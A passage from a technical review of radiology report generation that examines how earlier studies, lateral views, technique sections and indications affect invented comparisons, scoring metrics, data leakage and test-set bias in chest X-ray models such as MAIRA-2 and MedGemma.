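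When Banerjee and colleagues trained a model on the edited reports without the preference loss, the number of comparisons stayed almost unchanged. By their own estimate, GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references from those reports, leaving 23,169 lines that cite an earlier exam in 19,806 reports, or 1.17 per report. The trained model wrote 1.28 per report, so it seems to have copied the rate in its training data, as the averaging argument predicts. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that clean training data can't solve the problem without the preference loss.

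### How to count an invention

Every figure above depends on a method of finding comparisons in a report, and the simplest method is a keyword list. Banerjee and colleagues' list has 43 word fragments, including "lower", which also matches "right lower lobe". They checked the list against their expert readers on 165 generated reports. The number of references matched in 135 reports, and in most of the others the list gave a higher count. The list averaged 0.76 references per report, compared with 0.63 for the readers.

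Bannur and colleagues also used a language model, Llama3-70B, to judge whether a findings section refers to an earlier study. Its answers were correct for 96% to 98% of test reports from three archives. To detect invented views, they used a regular expression, a search pattern that matches phrases such as "PA and lateral", "lateral view" and "two views". It misses "seen on the lateral radiograph" and would wrongly count "no lateral view".

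Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RG4*, compared a keyword list with Llama3 on 200 reports that doctors had labelled. For comparisons, the keyword list did almost as well as Llama3 (F1 of 94.7 against 97.0). For views, the keyword list scored 78.6 and Llama3 scored 100, so the choice of method matters more there, at least with this list of keywords.

All of these methods detect whether a report mentions a comparison, but they don't check whether the comparison is true. Bannur and colleagues point out that a generated report and its reference may both contain comparisons, but about different things. If a model writes "worsened" and the radiologist wrote "improved", both reports count as mentioning a comparison.

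### MAIRA-2 without the earlier study

Bannur and colleagues ran the most complete set of ablations on these inputs. They removed the earlier study (the previous frontal film and its report), the comparison section, or both, in separate training-time and test-time ablations. The scores come from the 2,181 MIMIC-CXR test cases that have an earlier study, so any comparison made by a model that wasn't given that study is a guess. CheXbert F1 is the macro average over 14 observations.

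| Input removed | When | Findings that mention a comparison | CheXbert F1 | ROUGE-L | Logical precision | Logical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.6% | 43.7 | 38.4 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| Comparison section | Test only | 71.2% | 39.9 | 29.8 | 47.9 | 42.6 |
| Comparison section | Training and test | 86.4% | 41.9 | 34.9 | 52.7 | 46.4 |
| Earlier study | Test only | 72.9% | 39.2 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
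| Earlier study | Training and test | 82.8% | 40.0 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 47.4 |
| Both | Test only | 38.6% | 35.8 | 27.3 | 45.5 | 40.5 |
| Both | Training and test | 75.8% | 39.3 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 44.7 |

The model trained and tested without either input mentioned comparisons in three quarters of its reports. Training a model with both inputs and removing them only at testing roughly halved these invented comparisons, to 38.6% of reports.

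Retraining without the earlier study lowered CheXbert F1 by 3.7 points and left the wording score, ROUGE-L, almost unchanged. Retraining without the comparison section lowered ROUGE-L by 3.5 points and F1 by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the model uses the comparison section to determine whether to write about change, but needs the earlier film to describe the change correctly. Supplying the section without the film is therefore risky. The model retrained with only the comparison section mentioned comparisons in 82.8% of reports, because that section usually indicated that an earlier film existed, but the model had no access to the film.

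MAIRA-2's training data may explain why the comparison section matters so much. At least 38% of its examples came from a private collection of US reports in which the team couldn't link a patient's studies, so the model never received an earlier film for them, even though the reports could refer to one. In those examples, the comparison section was the clearest sign of whether the report would describe changes from an earlier film.

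The finished model's restraint also came with a loss of accuracy when both inputs were removed. Its F1 fell to 35.8, 3.5 points below the model that had never had them. The loss varies between models, since MedGemma-4B lost at most about a point in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. One possible reason for the loss is that patients with no earlier films are probably healthier on average. A model that has learned this may report too little disease when it isn't given a very sick patient's earlier films. The fall in logical recall, from 48.6 to 40.5, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, the loss should be smaller for patients who really have no earlier films.

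### Three background rates for one archive

Bannur and colleagues give three figures for how often radiologists refer to earlier studies: 40%, 75% and 92%. The 92% is the rate in the reference reports of the 2,181 test cases above, all of which had an earlier study. The 75% is their own rate for all of MIMIC-CXR, which includes patients without an earlier study. The 40% also covers all of MIMIC-CXR but comes from an earlier paper, so the gap between 40% and 75% probably reflects a different way of counting.

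Other counts of the same archive support the higher figure. Ramesh and colleagues' keywords gave 76%, although they also match some harmless uses of "change", and Nguyen and colleagues' keywords gave 53%. Wang and colleagues used a small classifier trained on Llama3's judgements and reported rates for four training groups, split by whether the patient had an earlier study and whether there was one view or several. Weighted by group size, these rates average about 69%.

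The interpretation of the ablation depends on which rate the model is compared with. The retrained model's 75.8% matches the rate for the archive but is well below the 92% for the patients it was describing. This fits the averaging argument, since the model can't distinguish patients who have been scanned before from those who haven't.

### MAIRA-2 without the side view and technique section

The experiment on views has the same design. It uses the 1,116 test cases that have a lateral view. Radiologists mentioned the lateral view in 35.6% of their reports on these cases.

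| Input removed | When | Findings that mention a lateral view | CheXbert F1 | ROUGE-L | Logical precision | Logical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.6% | 38.8 | 40.4 | 60.2 | 54.7 |
| Lateral view | Test only | 13.2% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 60.5 | 53.2 |
| Lateral view | Training and test | 38.2% | 39.1 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Technique section | Test only | 61.2% | 36.6 | 34.1 | 56.6 | 51.1 |
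| Technique section | Training and test | 36.3% | 36.1 | 37.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |
| Both | Test only | 5.1% | 35.2 | 31.5 | 57.7 | 49.1 |
| Both | Training and test | 36.1% | 39.0 | 36.8 | 58.5 | 53.7 |

A model trained without the lateral view or the technique section mentioned lateral views in 36.1% of its reports, almost exactly as often as radiologists did. The model trained with both but tested without them did so in only 5.1%. This result is much clearer than the one for comparisons, probably because it is easier to establish whether there was a lateral view. The model either receives a second image or it doesn't, whereas a radiologist may have looked at an earlier film that isn't in the archive.

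The evidence that the side view improves diagnosis is weaker. When the team withheld both inputs at test time, F1 for pleural effusion fell from 71.4 to 64.7. But the confidence intervals overlap (66.6 to 75.0 and 59.9 to 69.5), and the drop shows only how much the trained model relies on these inputs. A model retrained with neither input had almost the same overall F1 as the full model (39.0 against 38.8). MAIRA-2 may get much less from the side view than a radiologist would, and Bannur and colleagues suspect that it takes shortcuts through the text sections.

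The model retrained without the lateral view but with the technique section mentioned lateral views in 38.2% of its reports, because the technique section recorded that the radiographer had taken one. If a hospital gave such a model the technique section but not the lateral image, the model's reports would include sentences that are true of the examination but imply that the lateral image had been read.

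### What the technique section adds on its own

When only the technique section was withheld at test time, the model's mentions of lateral views rose to 61.2%, far above the radiologists' rate, even though it still had the lateral image. This is probably because radiologists need to list the views only once, so the list often goes in the findings when the technique section is blank, and the model seems to have learned this habit. Much of the 6-point fall in ROUGE-L would then come from an extra opening sentence such as "PA and lateral views of the chest".

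Retraining without the technique section lowered CheXbert F1 from 38.8 to 36.1, but the intervals again overlap. Kang and colleagues found a somewhat clearer benefit when they added MedGemma-4B's inputs one at a time. Adding the technique section after the images and indication raised the findings score by 1.17 points on the main test set, 1.63 on the radiologist-reviewed set and 3.39 on the validation set. For impressions, the gains were 0.88, 0.53 and 0.11. For findings, the technique section contributed more than the indication, which was added before it, or the comparison section and earlier studies, which were added after it.

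It isn't clear why a line such as "Chest single view" should help so much. Kang and colleagues' results give little support to the textbook reason, that knowing the technique helps in judging heart size on portable films, because the heart score barely changed even with all the context. The line may also act as a hint about the patient, since patients who get single portable films are more likely to have tubes, effusions and edema. A model could gain from that hint without interpreting the image any better.

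### Fewer inventions when the context is missing

Kang and colleagues also counted invented comparisons in reports from two versions of MedGemma-4B, one trained on single images and one trained with all the context. They tested both without any context and treated a report as containing an invented comparison if it included any of 33 words or phrases, such as "new", "stable", "worsened" or "compared to".

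| Reports with a comparison word | Trained on images alone | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, main test set | 28.5% | 13.3% |
| Findings, all 2,668 evaluation reports | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impressions, main test set | 45.6% | 27.0% |
| Impressions, all 3,955 evaluation reports | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The reduction appears in every evaluation set and agrees with Bannur and colleagues' result for a different model and a different way of counting. The exact percentages are less reliable. The word list includes "increased" and "decreased", which radiologists also use when describing a single film, as in "increased interstitial markings". It includes "comparison", so an accurate "no prior study for comparison" counts as an invented reference to an earlier study. It also leaves out "again", "remains" and "similar", which Ramesh and colleagues found in 11%, 9% and 5% of MIMIC-CXR reports.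 These errors partly cancel, and because both models are scored with the same list, the difference between them is more reliable than either figure.

Some of the quarter of impressions that still contain a comparison word are probably false alarms, but the training reports offer a better explanation. Wang and colleagues found that radiologists still made comparisons in many MIMIC-CXR training reports for patients with no earlier study: 39.9% of those with one view and 27.1% of those with several, or about 31% overall. The radiologist may have had an older film, a CT scan or images from elsewhere that the archive doesn't include. A model that perfectly matched the training reports would therefore still write comparisons for nearly a third of patients with no earlier study. The 25.8% for impressions and MAIRA-2's 38.6% are both near that rate. The rate for findings is lower, but the image-only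 model also wrote fewer comparisons there.

On this account, a blank field is the problem because it can mean either that the patient is new or that earlier films are missing from the data. An explicit "no comparison available" is a better signal, though it isn't foolproof. In one of Bannur and colleagues' examples, the study had no comparison, but MAIRA-2 still called the aorta "unchanged". In another, the indication mentioned a "previous pneumothorax", and the model wrote that it had cleared, without an earlier film to show this.

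### Matching each training report to its inputs

Wang and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity. They sorted MIMIC-CXR into four situations, according to whether the model would receive a side view, an earlier report, both or neither, and edited each training report to fit. Llama3-70B rewrote any sentence that the inputs couldn't support, the classifier checked the result, and the cycle repeated up to three times. The team discarded a report if the editing changed the diagnoses in its impression.

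In the single-view group without an earlier study, the share of training reports containing comparisons fell from 39.9% to 0.3%. In the single-view group with an earlier report, 77.4% still contained comparisons. This avoids the main loss in Ramesh and colleagues' approach, because the model is still trained on true comparisons when it has an earlier report.

The model trained on these reports, LLM-RG4, wrote unsupported references to comparisons, past procedures, views or messages to doctors in 1.5% of its reports when it had one film and no earlier study. Six other models that the team tested did so in 55% to 92% of theirs. This is strong evidence that ordinary training can suppress invented content if the reports are clean enough, contrary to what Banerjee and colleagues concluded. The 1.5% may be slightly too low, because the same classifier cleaned the training reports and marked the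 results, so any kind of comparison it overlooks would be missed both times. The figure also measures only whether the model had grounds for a comparison, not whether the comparison was correct. LLM-RG4 receives the earlier report but not the earlier film, so it has to judge change by comparing a new image with an old description.

### Does the model know which film is older?

An October 2026 experiment suggests that supplying the earlier film isn't enough. In *CPVB-RG*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that compares the current film with the patient's most recent earlier one, and added its inputs step by step. F1 here is CheXbert F1 over 14 observations.

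| Input | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Current examination | 0.311 | 0.152 |
| + earlier film, order not marked | 0.298 | 0.149 |
| + order of the films | 0.347 | 0.158 |
| + indication or history | 0.471 | 0.168 |
| + module that separates change from stable anatomy | 0.515 | 0.176 |

Adding the earlier film raised F1 only when the order of the films was marked. Without the marking, F1 fell slightly, perhaps because the model did not distinguish old from current disease. With it, F1 was 3.6 points higher than with the current examination alone. MAIRA-2 lost a similar 3.7 points without its earlier study, though the two F1 scores may not use the same average.

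The indication or history added far more, 12.4 points, even though it was added after the earlier film. That is several times the gain Nicolson and colleagues measured when they added the indication to an image-only model, and the design doesn't obviously explain the difference. All of these scores measure which conditions a report names, so even the 3.6-point gain doesn't show that the model got better at reporting whether a patient's condition had improved or worsened.

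## Whether higher scores mean more accurate reports

Nearly all the ablations of clinical context measure agreement with the reference report. The radiologist who wrote that report had the indication and often the earlier films, so a model given the same context can match the report more closely without detecting anything more in the image.

One way a model can score higher is by copying words from the indication. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that impressions sometimes repeat a few of these words, and that a model trained with the indication learns to do the same. They think this is why including the indication raised BERTScore from 0.464 to 0.479.

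Choosing which negative findings to mention can raise a score in the same way, since radiologists rule out a pneumothorax far more often when the indication names it. A program that never looked at the image could write "no pneumothorax" whenever the indication mentioned one and match the radiologist far more often than a program that wrote the sentence at random, but it would wrongly rule out every pneumothorax that the referring doctor had correctly suspected.

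Some of the improvement in scores from clinical context reflects more accurate reports, because a patient's history changes which diagnoses are likely. But a model can use the history without reading the image any better, and the referring doctor already knows the history.

### Inputs cut from the finished report

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information from the answer. Nicolson and colleagues followed the usual practice of taking the indication, history and comparison sections from the same finished reports whose findings and impression their model had to write. MIMIC-CXR keeps only the indications that radiologists wrote themselves. A radiologist who has just seen a collapsed lung may word the indication differently from the doctor who ordered the X-ray, though it's unclear how often this happens.

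The comparison section has a more obvious problem, because the radiologist decides which earlier films to consult, and that choice is a clue to whether the report will describe change. A hospital's computer can list a patient's earlier films before anyone reads the new one, but not which ones the radiologist will use.

Bannur and colleagues think MAIRA-2 may take shortcuts by using these sections. PadChest, a Spanish archive that lacks them, provides a rough check. MAIRA-2's ROUGE-L was lower there than on the MIMIC-CXR cases with an earlier study (28% against 38%), but its logical precision was slightly higher (57% against 53%). Bannur and colleagues suspect that the missing sections lowered the wording scores, but PadChest's reports also differ in style.

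Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, measured how strong leakage can be. Using 15,000 examinations from another public archive, ReXGradient-160K, they trained models to predict five labels that CheXbert had extracted from the findings and impression. A model given those two sections reached an AUC of 0.979. Deleting the names of the five conditions, along with synonyms and descriptive phrases, lowered it only to 0.973, so removing keywords does little to prevent leakage.

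By contrast, only seven of the 1,349 test indications directly named one of the five conditions, and deleting those terms changed the AUC by about 0.001. The indication's predictive value seems to come from symptoms and past illness rather than from naming the condition. However, Shahid and Iqbal assume that someone wrote the indication before the radiologist read the film, which the archive's sections don't prove.

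Nicolson and colleagues found a gain from patients' medicine lists. This is the best evidence that context helps without leakage, because the lists came from the emergency department and not from the radiologist's report.

### A test set unlike the training set

The size of a measured gain also depends on the test patients. According to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), the archive's developers labelled a sample of reports by hand, chosen to include enough of every abnormality. They then put every study from those patients into the test set. The validation set is a random sample of 500 patients. Nguyen and colleagues compared the reports in the three sets:

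| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 64,586 | 500 | 293 |
| Studies per patient | 3.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Reports labelled "no finding" | 41.3% | 40.9% | 19.8% |
| Negative mentions per report | 0.485 | 0.232 | 0.255 |

Patients with many X-rays were more likely to be selected for the test set, which probably explains why test patients have about 11 studies each. Test patients are also older, with a mean age of 67.7 compared with 56.9 for the whole archive, according to *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026). *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) found that, among reports that mention edema, about 52% in the test set mark it as present, compared with roughly 40% in the training set.

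In Bannur and colleagues' version of the data, 88.6% of test cases have an earlier study, compared with 64.2% of training cases. An average over this test set will therefore overstate how much earlier films would help for a typical patient. Scores also depend on the share of normal films. MAIRA-2's logical precision was 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR but 71% on IU X-ray, which it had not trained on. About 60% of the IU reports are normal and none of the cases has an earlier study, so the model had fewer abnormalities and no changes over time to describe.

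The selection of sicker patients can't fully explain the shortage of negative mentions in the test reports. The validation patients are a random sample, and their reports are normal about as often as the training reports but contain as few negative mentions as the test reports. Nguyen and colleagues also list 371,951 training reports, while the archive has only 227,835 studies, which suggests that they counted many reports more than once, probably once per image. Part of the shortage may come from how they prepared the three sets.

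The gap between training and test rates affected Nguyen and colleagues' results, whatever its cause. On the whole test set, their system that copies existing reports beat their LLaMA system by 2.9 points on conditions ruled out. On the reports whose indications name pneumothorax, where the training and test rates are closest, the LLaMA system scored 7.7 points higher. Nguyen and colleagues call MIMIC-CXR an inappropriate benchmark for report generation. This seems too strong for ablations, since every version of a model is scored on the same test set, but the size of a gain may not carry over to other patients.

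### Errors and habits in the reference report

Even with a representative test set, the reference report can be wrong. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, asked radiologists to judge reports against the images and accept those in which everything clinically relevant was correct. They rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. A model that copied one of those 30 exactly would get a perfect score for it.

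The team also compared 14 automatic scores with the radiologists' verdicts on 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 studies. GREEN agreed best with the radiologists, and CheXbert F1 did not agree at all, partly because it counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each. One model wrote all the reports, and the sample included only the studies that the radiologists finished in the time available. CheXbert F1 is also much noisier for a single report than for a whole test set. Still, the result weakens any claim of better reporting that rests on CheXbert F1 alone.

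Correlations across patients partly reflect how hard each film is to read. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) avoided this by comparing reports on the same film. They used 50 studies with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors. They checked how often each score ranked a pair of reports in the same order as the radiologists did.

A correct reference can also favour one model over another because of its author's writing style. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (September 2026), Jeong, Li and colleagues tested nine models on four archives with nine scores. They used a language model to rewrite each reference report in up to 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings, switching to bullet points or changing the terminology. A second step rejected rewrites that altered the clinical meaning. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten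 reports and found a major discrepancy in only six.

Jeong and colleagues then measured how far each rewrite moved the average scores. The last column of the table gives the range covering the middle half of these changes, averaged over the 12 rewrites and divided by the score's normal variation between models and archives. A dash means the figure is not available.

| Score | Correlation with radiologists' verdicts (Kontogeorgis and colleagues) | Same-film pairs ranked correctly (Schwartz and colleagues) | Spread after rewriting (Jeong and colleagues) |
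|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | – | 76.9% | 0.08 |
| GREEN | 0.70 | 73.9% | 0.25 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 | – | 0.51 |
| RaTEScore | 0.40 | – | 0.38 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 | 65.3% | 0.74 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.13 | 59.3% | – |

Guessing would rank 50% of the pairs correctly. The scores that agree better with radiologists also tend to depend less on the style of the reference.

In one case, a model missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly reported no other abnormality of the pleura. GREEN scored the report 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against an equivalent reference that summarised the normal findings in fewer words.

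Rewriting the reference reports can reverse a model ranking. On MIMIC-CXR, the model Libra significantly beat CheXOne on RadCliQ with the original references. With the rewritten ones, Libra won in two of the 12 settings, tied in four and lost in six. Much of this effect comes from vocabulary. On ReXGradient-160K, MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma-4B in 0.7%, so references that merge the heart and mediastinum into one phrase favour MedVersa.

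Jeong and colleagues didn't vary the clinical context, but their result is relevant to studies that do. If style alone can change a score this much, any input that helps a model predict the radiologist's style will also raise the score. They recommend scoring models against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary.

### Findings that nobody mentions

Reports and images also differ in how many findings they cover. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from people who read the images with labels from people who read only the reports. The image readers' agreed labels rule out pneumothorax on 98.5% of 650 films, while the two report readers found an explicit denial in only 19% and 20% of the reports. For the rest, anyone scoring a report must decide whether to treat an unmentioned finding as absent.

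Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, tested how much it matters how a checker treats findings left off a checklist. One model filled in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray, sometimes leaving findings out. A second model, the checker, used the checklist without the image to judge whether it supported a sentence from a report. When the checklist didn't mention effusion, the eight checkers accepted a correct "no pleural effusion" at rates from 1.0% to 97.0%.

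The team had trained the checklist model by rewarding it when the checker reached the right verdict. They measured the benefit of training by the checkers' sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a checker that ignores the image. They then put the findings in the same saved checklists in a fixed order and marked every unmentioned finding as absent. The measured benefit rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points with the checker used in training, and fell from 7.0 to 3.1 with an independent medical checker. Neither change was statistically clear alone, but the difference between the two changes was (6.2 points, interval 2.0 to 10.5). The labels came from reports, so the experiment doesn't measure clinical accuracy.

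The same decision affects experiments on the indication, because the indication most clearly changes which absent conditions a report mentions. If CheXbert F1 counts only the conditions present, a report that says "no pneumothorax" scores the same as one that doesn't mention pneumothorax, so this effect doesn't show up in the score. RadGraph F1 gives credit for "no pneumothorax" if the reference contains it, whether or not the model used the image. In an extreme case, Schwartz and colleagues found that a report with no findings scored higher than MAIRA-2's report on between 1.0% and 90.7% of 150 studies, depending on the metric.

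### Scores that use the patient's context

Two scores published in 2026 take the indication into account. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the abnormal findings in both reports and weight each by its importance for the patient's age and indication. An urgent finding counts 1, one that changes treatment 0.5, a minor one 0.25 and an expected one 0. For example, calcium in the aorta counts 0 in a 75-year-old but may count 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

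When the matched findings have no errors of detail, the score is the weight of the matched findings minus the weight of the false ones, divided by the total weight in the reference. The feverish man's reference report lists consolidation (0.5), effusion (0.5) and a correctly placed drain (0.25). A model that reports the first two but wrongly adds edema (0.5) and a slightly large heart (0.25) scores (1.0 − 0.75) / 1.25, or 0.20. Leaving out the heart finding would double the score to 0.40. If the result is negative, a different formula keeps the score above −1.

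In a 30-case test that its developers designed, CRIMSON ranked reports as three chest radiologists did in every case, while no other score matched the radiologists in more than 10. The test contained the kinds of case that CRIMSON was built to handle, so the independent comparison by Schwartz and colleagues is more informative. In that comparison, CRIMSON's lead over GREEN was small. CRIMSON also ignores normal findings, so a model can't raise its score by copying negatives, but it gets no credit for answering "pneumothorax?" with "no pneumothorax".

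Schwartz and colleagues' RadRef score can give that credit without a reference report. A vision-language model estimates the probability *p* that each of up to 69 findings is present in the image. Reporting a finding as present scores *p* − 0.75, reporting it as absent scores 0.25 − *p*, and not mentioning it scores 0. For example, reporting that there is no pneumothorax scores 0.23 if its probability is 0.02, but −0.70 if its probability is 0.95. RadRef gives more weight to findings that matter for the indication and to those for which the model's estimates are more confident.

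RadRef ranked 73.1% of same-film pairs correctly, close to GREEN's result, although it gave tied scores to more than a third of the pairs. Its rankings got worse when Schwartz and colleagues swapped in other patients' X-rays, so it depends on the image. Its main weakness is that it treats another model's reading as the truth, so it will count a mistake as correct if both that model and the report-writing model make it. It also doesn't score side, severity or change over time, so it can't detect an invented comparison with an earlier X-ray.

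### What a sound test would need

A sound test would start with labels from several radiologists who look at the images, such as those Agarwal and colleagues collected from five chest specialists. Labels that software extracts from reports are a weak substitute. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one expert disagreed with the MIMIC-CXR label for 58 of 120 images and another for 49, and in most of these cases the original report supported the expert. For diagnoses that depend on the history, such as pneumonia, later scans or laboratory results would be a better standard than anyone's reading of a single film.

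The indication should be the text the referring doctor sent, saved before the radiologist opened the film. The list of earlier films should come from the hospital's image archive instead of the report's comparison section.

The findings and impression sections need separate scores because context affects them differently, and Kang and colleagues keep separate test sets for the two. Researchers should count errors by severity and count false negations separately from omitted negatives, since a single F1 score can rise while dangerous errors increase. The 3,269 studies in the MIMIC-CXR test set come from only 293 patients, so confidence intervals should treat patients, not reports, as the independent units. Shahid and Iqbal did this by resampling whole patients.

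The test also needs a control that receives all the text but no image. Comparing it with the full model shows how much the image contributes. In Shahid and Iqbal's experiment, the indication alone reached an AUC of 0.749, and adding two images raised it only to 0.780. Their image network was trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays, so a better one would probably have added more.

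## Tests of general-purpose models with the history alone, the image alone and both

General-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini accept text, images or both without retraining, which makes a text-only control easy to run. Researchers give a model the same case as text alone, as images alone and as both. They subtract the image-only score from the score with both to measure what the text adds, and subtract the text-only score from it to measure what the images add.

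One of these differences can be much larger than the other. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR were normal or abnormal. The 1,000 cases were split evenly between the two, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Text alone | Image alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
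| GPT-5 | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 68% | 83% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 80% | 50% | 81% |

Adding the text to the film raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 15 points (last two columns), but the model was just as accurate with the text alone. The text may have contained more than the history, because Restrepo and colleagues describe it in one place as the indication or history and in another as a report of the findings.

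A reader who used both the text and the image sensibly could also score no higher than with the text alone. Suppose the text alone gives a yes-or-no verdict that is right 83% of the time, the image alone gives one that is right 68% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that the text's verdict is right are 83 to 17, or 4.9 to 1, and the odds for the image's are 68 to 32, or 2.1 to 1. When the two disagree, the text is more likely to be right, by about 2.3 to 1. The best policy is to follow the text every time, which keeps accuracy at 83%. A reader who also weighed how clear each verdict was would gain a little from the image. So if adding the image doesn't raise a model's score, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the image, and a 15-point gain from adding the text is no evidence that it reads the image better.

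In *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, DeepSeek solved 30% of 138 visual cases in internal medicine from the image alone and 75% when a brief history was added. The comparison doesn't show how many it would have solved from the history alone, so even this large gain is hard to interpret.

Most of these tests score a diagnosis, which is closer to a report's impression than to its findings. They don't test whether a model correctly describes an abnormality's side, size or change, or mentions relevant negatives. For report writing, they are mainly useful for their method and for showing that a model's accuracy can come mostly from the text.

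The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes an example of report drafting for a chest film showing metastases in both lungs. From the film alone, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 all read it as pneumonia or COVID-19. When the patient's history was added, Gemini and Claude named the metastases, while GPT-5.4 still wrote pneumonia. All three had noticed an abnormality without the history, so the history seems to have changed how they explained it more than whether they detected it. This is a single case, and a competing model's developers chose it.

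### Teaching cases and routine cases

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a larger test called RadM-Bench, with 720 cases spread evenly over nine branches of radiology. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public online collection, and half are routine cases from a Chinese hospital, with histories in Chinese. The team tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on the history alone and on the history with key images that a radiologist had picked. For the routine cases, they also tested the history with the full scan, given as a sequence of video frames. They did not test images alone, so RadM-Bench measures what images add to the history but not what the history adds to images.

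Each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written each list, gave each diagnosis 1 point for the right kind of disease, 2 if it also specified either the organ or the cause, and 3 if it specified both. The team multiplied these points by 1.0 for the top diagnosis, 0.8 for the next, and so on down to 0.2, and kept the highest result. If the correct diagnosis was hereditary angioedema (a swelling disorder) of the small bowel, "hereditary angioedema" in second place would score 2 × 0.8, or 1.6.

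| Model | Teaching cases, history | Teaching cases, history and key images | Routine cases, history | Routine cases, history and key images | Routine cases, history and full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

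Adding key images to the history raised all ten models' scores by 20% to 139%, but every model averaged less than half of the 3 possible points. On teaching cases, the four models in the table scored 42% to 56% as much with the history alone as with both inputs, compared with 63% to 75% on routine cases. The routine cases had longer histories (a median of 76 words against 39) and fewer key images (two against six), which probably explains much of the difference. Some teaching cases may also have been in the models' training data, since Eurorad has been online for many years, but Wu and colleagues didn't test for this.

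The gain from key images overstates what the models could do in a hospital, because a radiologist had already searched the scan and picked the slices that showed the disease. When the models received every frame instead, all eight that could process so many scored 5% to 31% lower than with the key images. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than it had from the history alone. This test was also harder than it needed to be, because the full scans were compressed videos with fixed brightness and contrast, which a radiologist would adjust while reading.

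How much the history helped depended on its wording. When Wu and colleagues machine-translated the Chinese histories into English, o3's score fell from 0.59 to 0.40, and eight of the other nine models also did significantly worse. They think the translation lost clinical detail.

### Reading the scan and interpreting the findings

A wrong diagnosis can come from misreading the scan or from drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) separates these errors in 191 difficult brain and spine cases, also from Eurorad. Each model started with a short history, requested scans one at a time and then gave a diagnosis, scored from 0 to 1. The average score across several models was 0.39. It fell to 0.26 with the history alone and rose only to 0.42 when the models received all the images at once.

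Adding an expert's written findings to the images raised the score the most, to 0.58. The findings would have added little if the models had read the scans as well as the expert, so reading scans was a major weakness. It was not the only one, because the models were often wrong even with the findings.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, tested only the step from findings to impression. They gave DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o radiologists' written findings for 301 patients, without any images. They then added the patient's main complaint (or, for breast disease, a fuller history), and finally the key laboratory results. All the patients later had surgery, and a pathologist's examination of the tissue established the diagnosis.

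The table gives the share of correct diagnoses as a range over the three models. The second column gives the share that would be correct if the answer were always the most common disease, calculated from the number of patients with each disease.

| Disease | Most common disease every time | Findings | Findings and complaint or history | Findings, complaint or history, and laboratory results | Radiologists' original reports |
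|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver (101 patients) | 47.5% | 64.4–68.3% | 69.3–72.3% | 72.3–76.2% | 81.2% |
| Lung (92 patients) | 71.7% | 68.5–75.0% | 69.6–78.3% | 69.6–71.7% | 87.0% |
| Breast (108 patients) | 63.0% | 64.8–67.6% | 64.8–65.7% | 63.9–65.7% | 60.2% |

Only the liver results improved at each step for all three models, by seven or eight patients in total. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blood markers matter more for liver disease. No gain from clinical information was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 100 patients per disease, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

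For lung and breast disease, the models hardly did better than a program that always gave the same answer. GPT-4o did not correctly diagnose any of the 24 benign lung lesions, whatever information it was given. Everyone in the study had a lesion suspicious enough to remove, so calling nearly everything cancer was usually correct. A history can't help much if a model defaults to the most common cancer.

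The comparison with radiologists is biased in both directions. The radiologists had the images, and probably the patient's notes and earlier scans. But for breast disease, the team counted a report as wrong if it gave only a risk category without naming a disease, which probably explains why the radiologists appear to do worst there. The radiologists may also have written their findings with the history in mind, so even the findings-only version probably included some clinical context.

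### Board examination questions without the pictures

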